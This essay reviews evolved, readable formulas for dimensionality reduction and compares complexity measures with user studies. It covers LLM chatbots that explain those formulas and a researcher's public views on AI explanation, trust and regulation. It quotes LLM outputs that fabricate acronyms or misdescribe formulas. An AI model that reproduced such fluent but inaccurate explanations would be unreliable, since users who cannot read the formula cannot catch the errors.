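The team compared GP-EMaL with GP-MaL-MO on seven datasets, again by training classifiers on the new dimensions. To compare complexity, they counted nodes, difficult operations and distinct features rather than using their own measure, which only GP-EMaL had optimised. On most datasets, GP-EMaL was about as accurate with much smaller trees. On the handwritten digits, it reached about 97% accuracy with as few as 40 nodes, while GP-MaL-MO reached about 93% with 100.

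Simplicity reduced accuracy more clearly on COIL20. A typical GP-EMaL model had 20 trees, the largest with seven nodes, and reached 94.2% accuracy. The GP-MaL-MO model had 29 trees, the largest with 31 nodes, and reached 99.1%. The GP-MaL-MO model appears to be the mostly trivial one from the previous section, so its few large trees account for the difference in readability.

Isolet, the dataset of spoken letters, was the hardest. Even GP-EMaL's most complex models stayed about 10% below a classifier that used all 617 features. GP-MaL-MO matched that classifier, but only with models of about 1,000 nodes and 300 distinct features, too large for anyone to read in practice.

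### Do the measures reflect what people understand?

Cravens and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability is subjective. They define an interpretable model as one with a simple tree, which they can measure, and leave user testing to future work. The GP-tSNE experiments did not include user tests either. Both papers show that the search can reduce a chosen measure of complexity, but neither shows that people understand the resulting formulas better.

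Others have tested readers, though on different formulas. For Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, 334 people answered multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Some questions asked for the output given certain inputs, and others asked how the formula behaves, such as whether it stays within bounds. The researchers combined the share of correct answers with the respondents' confidence into a score and fitted this model to it:

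score = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × direct nestings of one non-arithmetic operation in another

A sum of ten terms has 19 nodes and nine operations, so its predicted score is 70.8. The formula sin(cos(x)) has only three nodes, but its predicted score is 66.2. The model therefore predicts that people would find the sum slightly easier, whereas a search that measured simplicity by node count would strongly favor sin(cos(x)).

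The survey supports one of GP-EMaL's main ideas, that nested non-arithmetic operations deserve a heavier penalty than extra additions. It doesn't support a penalty that grows exponentially, and it provides no evidence about lopsided trees. The non-arithmetic operations in the survey were powers, roots, sines and cosines, so it is unclear whether readers find a maximum or a ReLU as hard. The model explains only about half the variation in scores, and the questions tested whether people could work with a formula, not whether they learned anything about the data. In the dermatology example, knowing what feature 21 meant was the useful step.

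Virgolin and colleagues also used the model as a search goal in place of node count. The resulting formulas were often slightly longer but had fewer non-arithmetic operations, and they were at least as accurate on most datasets. The researchers chose node count as the baseline partly because it was the only measure they had found used specifically to promote interpretability, with GP-tSNE as their example.

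Two later sources describe further problems with relying on size. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023), an analysis of a competition between formula-finding programs, points out that some constructions make a formula harder to read while barely adding to its size. In *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024), Kacprzyk and van der Schaar argue that a formula has to grow with the number of variables, so a strict size limit rules out problems with many variables. They prefer models whose parts a reader can understand separately and then combine. Some of Lensen's models come close to this. A model with 20 small trees, one for each dimension, is easier to read than one large tree with the same number of nodes, but the reader still has to work out what the 20 dimensions mean together.

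### Searching only among small formulas

It may seem wasteful to evolve large trees if they are unreadable. In *Less is More* (2022), Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues call for research to focus on searching among simple models. They say that, in their experience, models with more than 100 components are too large to interpret. The GP-tSNE team stopped its detailed analysis at about that size. Both limits are expert judgements rather than results from tests with readers.

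Lensen and colleagues had tried something similar. When they restricted GP-tSNE to simple trees, the results were much poorer, and the small trees had a much higher cost than small trees from the full search. They explain that large trees often find a good arrangement first, and that crossover and mutation then remove unnecessary branches, so the improvement "trickles down" to smaller models. They give no figures for this experiment, so the size of the loss is unclear.

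The two positions are compatible. Virgolin and colleagues say that ordinary crossover and mutation work badly on small trees because they replace or stack whole blocks, which tends to make trees grow. GP-tSNE used these operations, so Virgolin's group would expect a simple size limit to fail there. They propose a different kind of search and point to their own algorithm, GP-GOMEA, which achieved some of the best trade-offs between accuracy and size on a large benchmark for predicting numbers. Neither paper tests whether it would do as well at making plots.

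They also call for user studies and better measures of interpretability. In their clinical projects, they needed several sessions with users to find out what those users wanted, which suggests that no fixed complexity score will suit everyone.

### Explaining formulas with a chatbot

Another approach is to leave the formula as it is and explain it in words. *Explaining Genetic Programming Trees using Large Language Models* (Maddigan, Lensen and Xue, 2024) describes the team's website, GP4NLDR, which evolves trees and lets users ask a chatbot about them. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's language models, mainly GPT-3.5. The site sends the model the formulas, the accuracy before and after dimensionality reduction and, for smaller datasets, the names of the features, but none of the raw data. If a question contains certain technical terms, the site also adds passages from the team's papers to the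 prompt.

The researchers tried it on three datasets, asking questions a layperson might ask and checking the answers against the trees by hand. They did not count errors over a large set of questions, and left evaluation by other people to future work.

One case shows how an explanation can be fluent without describing the formula. The team reduced a dataset on wine to two dimensions. The first is simply the level of flavanoids. Because the features run from 0 to 1, several parts of the second formula have no effect, and it simplifies to:

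(alcohol + colour intensity + 0.595) × s

The factor s is 0.5 whenever proline, an amino acid, is no higher than colour intensity, so proline makes no difference for some wines. When proline is higher, s rises, but never above 0.73. When asked to explain this dimension further, the chatbot named the right three features, called their role crucial and added that proline contributes to flavour and alcohol affects taste. It did not mention how the formula combines them, so much the same answer would have fitted any formula containing those features.

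An answer about the skin data was more misleading. A user asked, "What if I am really old and itchy?" The chatbot correctly matched this to the features for age and itching and reported that neither appears in the trees. It then concluded that they are less relevant to the type of skin condition. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the search didn't use the diagnoses. It looked for formulas that preserve the order of neighbours, and a feature can help with diagnosis without being needed to preserve that order.

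Language models can also invent facts. When the team asked ChatGPT what GP-MaL was, without their tailored prompt, it replied that the name stood for "Generative Pretrained Transformer for Malicious Software". The prompt and retrieved passages generally prevented such inventions, but the team says there is no robust solution. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-3.5, but a user who can't read the formula would still have no way to check the answer.

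In the master's thesis *Talk to GP*, written at Delft University of Technology, Sweijen (2024) criticises GP4NLDR on this point and describes an alternative. A language model only translates the user's question into a command, and ordinary code then runs the command on the formula and fills in a prepared answer. This prevents invented answers, but the system can still mistranslate a question and answer a different one. It can also handle only questions programmed in advance.

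Sweijen also tested the system with six people who work with genetic programming. They generally found it easier to use than a basic programming notebook, and all said it made the models easier to interpret. This is more user evidence than GP4NLDR has, but it consists of opinions from a few experts, and the experiment did not measure whether they understood the models correctly.

### Explaining single predictions and scheduling rules

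Lensen has also worked on explaining models that are not formulas. In *Intepretable Local Explanations Through Genetic Programming*, Andersen, Lensen and colleagues (2024) evolved local explanations, which are post hoc explanations of a single prediction by an opaque model rather than of the whole model. A person refused a loan, for example, mainly needs to know what mattered in their case. The explanations matched the original models about as faithfully as leading methods did and used fewer features. The researchers describe them as more comprehensible for that reason, so this work also uses a count as a proxy for understanding.

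Xu, Liu and Ong (2025), a group in Singapore, have since taken up the idea of pairing evolved formulas with a language model. In *EvoSpeak*, they evolved rules for deciding which job a factory should process next and on which machine. ChatGPT analyzes existing rules and writes new ones to start the search, then explains the results in plain language. The new starting rules led to significantly better schedules in three of six tests with a single goal and made no significant difference in the other three. Xu and colleagues give an example of the explanations but did not test them in a user study.

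In that example, ChatGPT wrongly says that one of the rules uses "slack", the spare time before a job is due, along with transport times. The rule uses transport times but contains neither slack nor the due date. Another rule subtracts the number of jobs in a queue from itself, which always gives zero, and the explanation doesn't mention this. Anyone who reads the rules can spot both problems, but the explanations are meant for people who find the rules too hard to read.

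## From readable models to trust and safety in Lensen's public commentary

Lensen's papers argue that formulas should be readable because people may have to rely on them. In the GP-MaL-MO paper, Lensen and colleagues say that interpreting a mapping through the original features is particularly important in tasks such as medical diagnosis, credit scoring and judging whether climate models are trustworthy. In the GP-EMaL paper, Cravens and colleagues add that practitioners in high-risk fields such as healthcare need to know which features drive a model's output. They also warn that unexplainable methods can have ethical and legal consequences in regulated sectors, citing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

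Both passages come from introductions, and neither paper tests a formula in a bank or a hospital. The formulas only compress data, so another model has to decide who gets a loan. In the experiments, that second model was often a random forest, which is itself hard to read. A bank using the same setup might still be unable to explain its loan decisions, even if it could explain the compressed features.

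### Public statements on explanation

When Lensen discusses explanation in public, he mostly talks about decisions that affect people. In *Could AI play a role in the justice system* (November 2022), he and Marcin Betkier, a law lecturer, described a model that predicts prison sentences. They trained it on 302 New Zealand assault cases, with sentences from zero to 14.5 years, and tested it on 50 new ones, where its average error was just under 12 months.

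Readers can see which phrases the model weights most heavily. "Firearm" predicted a longer sentence, as one might expect, but so did "young person" and "taxi", while "Facebook" predicted a shorter one. Lensen and Betkier presented the model as a way to study sentencing, and said most people would want humans to make the final decision.

In Smooth Brain Society's podcast *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, recorded before New Zealand's October 2023 election, Lensen said that the ecologists and lawyers he works with wouldn't really trust an accurate black box, because they couldn't check what it was doing and want to know why it gives its results. He also suggested a law requiring algorithms that use someone's personal data to be able to show that person how they used the data and produced the outcome.

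His election article that October, *Why ignoring the threat of AI puts everyone at risk* (2023), did not repeat the suggestion. He noted that EU privacy law may give people a right to an explanation, but his own recommendations included informed consent for the use of data, policing of deepfakes and rules on what may be automated.

A month later, a working group that included Lensen published *Explainable AI* (2023), a white paper for the AI Forum, an association of New Zealand's AI developers, users and researchers. *Explainable AI* argues that the need for explanation depends on the stakes, so a medical diagnosis needs more explanation than a targeted advertisement. It recommends genetic programming as one alternative to black boxes, partly because the evolutionary process "provides transparency into the model's creation". This reason is weak because knowing that selection and mutation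 produced a formula doesn't explain why that particular formula works, just as knowing how engineers train a neural network doesn't explain its answers.

Lensen made his clearest public link between explanation and trust in October 2025, in RNZ's *Putting AI to use in Aotearoa*. He described a trade-off between models that perform very well and "ones that we can sort of trust". He said the worst thing a computer scientist can do is hand someone a clever tool and tell them to just trust it.

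The following month, The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* applied the issue to the Official Information Act, which lets New Zealanders request information about decisions made about them. The article points out that this process no longer works properly if an AI system can't explain its part in a decision. The passage draws on an interview with Lensen, but this point is in the reporter's words.

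### Public statements on regulation and safety

Lensen gives explanation a smaller part in his commentary on regulation. In *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’* (July 2025), he criticised the government's decision to rely on existing laws and voluntary guidance. He wrote that modern deep learning models are so "complex and impenetrable" that it can be impossible to determine how they reached a decision. However, he did not call for readable models, and instead favoured the EU's system of risk categories, with risk assessments and human oversight for high-risk uses.

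That September, he and Chris McGavin wrote an open letter to political leaders asking for cross-party support for risk-based regulation and a national AI oversight body. More than 20 experts signed it at first, and The Spinoff later reported over 500 signatures. In the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, Lensen listed deepfakes, fraud, biased decisions, carbon emissions, loss of intellectual property and interference with democracy as harms. He said regulation would reduce harm and increase public trust, but did not mention explainability.

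In April 2026, *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?*, by Lensen, Plaut and colleagues, proposed that New Zealand work with like-minded countries to press technology companies for safeguards such as watermarking, mandatory human oversight, environmental reporting and audits for bias. Interpretability was again not among the examples, although an auditor might find a readable model easier to examine.

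On 15 September 2026, after the heads of AI companies had called for international cooperation to slow AI development, Lensen discussed the idea in a Q&A for the Science Media Centre, *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026). He said he would "love to see" a global agreement to slow AI, but found it hard to imagine in the current geopolitical climate. He compared the problem with climate change, where the Paris Agreement has not kept warming below its target. He said the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer succeeded because there was a clear alternative and acting cost much less.

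Lensen also called New Zealanders' distrust of AI a good thing, since naive use risks unintended consequences and wasted resources. He proposed a national AI institute to govern the technology's use and prepare for harms, including existential ones. He did not mention interpretability in making any of these points.

That proposal is notably broad, given that in the 2023 podcast a speaker, evidently Lensen, said he focused on more immediate threats than an AI takeover. When the host asked whether not knowing how AI works raises the risk that it will become sentient, the speaker did not see a direct connection with explainable AI. He added, however, that it is better to prepare for a very unlikely worst case than to assume all will be well.

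Lensen also has a commercial interest in this debate through LensenMcGavin AI, a consultancy he helped launch in 2025. McGavin, his co-author on the open letter, is the other director. New rules would probably bring the firm more work. Lensen declared his role in the Q&A on the letter and again in Lensen and Geddis (2026), an article on AI and elections. His calls for explanation and regulation predate the firm, but his commercial interest is still a reason to judge the proposals on their merits.

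### Does readability lead to safety?

Lensen's remarks suggest an argument from readable formulas to safer AI, though he has not set it out in full. People can check a readable model, checking can justify trusting it, and justified trust makes its use safer. Each step holds only under certain conditions.

Anyone reading the sentencing model can see that the phrase "young person" lengthens a predicted sentence and ask whether it should. That question might never come up with an opaque model. But the phrase's weight isn't enough to answer it. The phrase may refer to young victims, which would make sense, or to young offenders, which would be alarming, or the link may be a coincidence among the 302 cases. Lensen and Betkier left the question to future research, and answering it would probably require going back to the court judgments.

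Seeing how a model works can make its errors harder to spot. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But those shown a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The study did not use evolved formulas, but its result is a reason to test them with users. The papers on GP-tSNE and GP-EMaL include no such tests.

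A report quoted in Digital.govt.nz's *How might an AI explain itself* concludes that an explanation only experts can follow is not enough under current New Zealand law. A dermatologist might understand a sum of seven skin measurements, but many patients would need someone to explain it.

Even a successful check can lower trust in a model. A judge who saw that "Facebook" shortens sentences would have good reason to rely on the model less. In 2025 Lensen attributed public distrust partly to a lack of understanding and said that regulation would increase trust, while in 2026 he welcomed distrust. He may want people to trust systems only as much as the systems deserve, which would make the two positions compatible.

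People can't tell how much to trust a model just by reading it, because a clear formula can still be inaccurate or unfair. Only testing on the 50 new cases revealed that the sentencing model is wrong by almost a year on average, which is a small error for a ten-year sentence but a very large one for a six-month sentence. The article doesn't include a comparison with the error from predicting the average sentence every time.

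People may also rely on a model without checking it. The AI Forum warns of automation bias, the tendency to prefer a system's suggestion even when contradictory information is correct. In the podcast, Lensen's student Amer Hussain described a project on nutrients in fish in which the biochemists wanted to see how the model worked. The industry partners, he said, only wanted good results and would blame the researchers if anything went wrong.

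Justified trust makes a model safer to use only if someone can reject or correct its output. New Zealand's public accident insurer, ACC, uses a model to approve straightforward claims quickly, and staff review the rest. In the podcast, Lensen called this a safeguard but wondered whether claims that miss out on fast approval are less likely to be approved in the end. If so, the human review could be biased, and even a perfectly readable model wouldn't reveal it.

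Several of the harms Lensen lists have little to do with whether anyone can read the model. A deepfake does the same damage whether or not its victim understands the software that made it. Readability is most useful against biased or mistaken decisions about individuals. For fraud, deepfakes and carbon emissions, the argument for safety has to rely on the regulation and oversight he also calls for.

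One example in the white paper comes close to meeting all these conditions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a health innovation team in Auckland built a tool to predict which patients would need hospital care. The team used logistic regression, which gives each factor a visible weight, because clinical staff needed to interpret the model quickly. Given a patient who went to hospital and one who didn't, the tool would rank the first as higher risk about 82% of the time. The 10% of people it ranked highest accounted for roughly 60% of admissions. An outside organisation reviewed the method, and staff used the scores to decide whom to prioritise.

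This case had a readable model, a test of accuracy and people able to act on the results. But the white paper doesn't compare the tool with an opaque one or measure how much its readability contributed to patient care. The tool also wasn't an evolved formula. Lensen may study a similar setting himself, as Victoria University of Wellington lists a Royal Society grant to him for explainable AI in cancer care that runs until March 2028.

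### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a stronger argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin begins by arguing that if a post hoc explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. An explanation that doesn't match perfectly is sometimes wrong, and a user can't tell when.

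Rudin also disputes that people must usually give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and prior offences. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to assess the risk of reoffending. On data from Florida, a short list of rules predicted new arrests about as accurately. It predicted an arrest within two years for:

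- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The rules are valuable partly because they are easy to dispute. A defendant can point out that their prior offences were miscounted, and a legislator can ask whether sex should be a factor. Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

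The philosopher Alex John London replied that same year in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and testing showed that it worked. London argues that medicine should likewise judge AI mainly by careful tests of its accuracy and reliability, since insisting on an explanation could deny patients a better diagnosis.

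Rudin's rule applies when a readable model is equally accurate, and London's reply matters most when it is less accurate, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Rudin and London disagree largely about how often each situation arises, which depends on the task. London's approach also relies on tests that resemble real use. When the tests don't, a readable model offers some protection, because an expert might notice a rule that will fail in a new hospital.

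The white paper describes black boxes as often unnecessary for structured data, but also describes a "fundamental trade-off" between performance and explainability. Lensen also assumed a trade-off in his remarks to RNZ, which puts him closer to London than to Rudin on this point. In his group's experiments, GP-EMaL's simpler formulas lost accuracy on the photographs of objects but not on the handwritten digits. Neither dataset involves the kind of decision Rudin has in mind, and her claim about accuracy depends on meaningful features rather than pixels.

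### Models too large to read

Much of Lensen's commentary, however, is about systems such as ChatGPT, which no evolved formula could replace. According to the AI Forum, GPT-3, already an old model, has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. An evolved formula short enough to read has perhaps 100 nodes at most, and it can't write an essay or hold a conversation.

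Lensen doesn't claim that genetic programming could make language models readable, though this objection would be decisive if he did. He describes explainable AI as including simpler models as well as methods that probe complex models for clues. The white paper lists several such methods for language models and warns about their limits. For example, attention maps show which words a model gives weight to as it produces an answer, but those words may not be what determined the answer.

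Recent research shows how different this task is from reading a tree. A neural network is made of many small units called neurons. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to label. Its researchers were more hopeful in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), which found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

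However, the features in the skin data already have known meanings. Feature 21 is a clinical sign that doctors had already defined, and the formula shows exactly how it is used. Researchers who study a language model first have to work out what each neuron represents, then how huge numbers of neurons combine to produce an answer. Progress on the first problem doesn't by itself solve the second. Evolved formulas avoid both problems by staying small, so success with them is little evidence that anyone can understand a language model.

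The research is more relevant to decisions that don't need a language model, such as whether to approve a loan or a benefit. These decisions often depend on a table of facts about a person, and a short formula or list of rules may work well enough. The law Lensen suggested in the podcast would push organisations towards such models, provided that regulators required explanations to match the actual calculation. If regulators accepted any plausible account, an organisation could use a language model to make the decision and then ask it to write the explanation. That explanation could be misleading, as answers from Lensen's group's own chatbot could sound convincing without describing how the formula worked.
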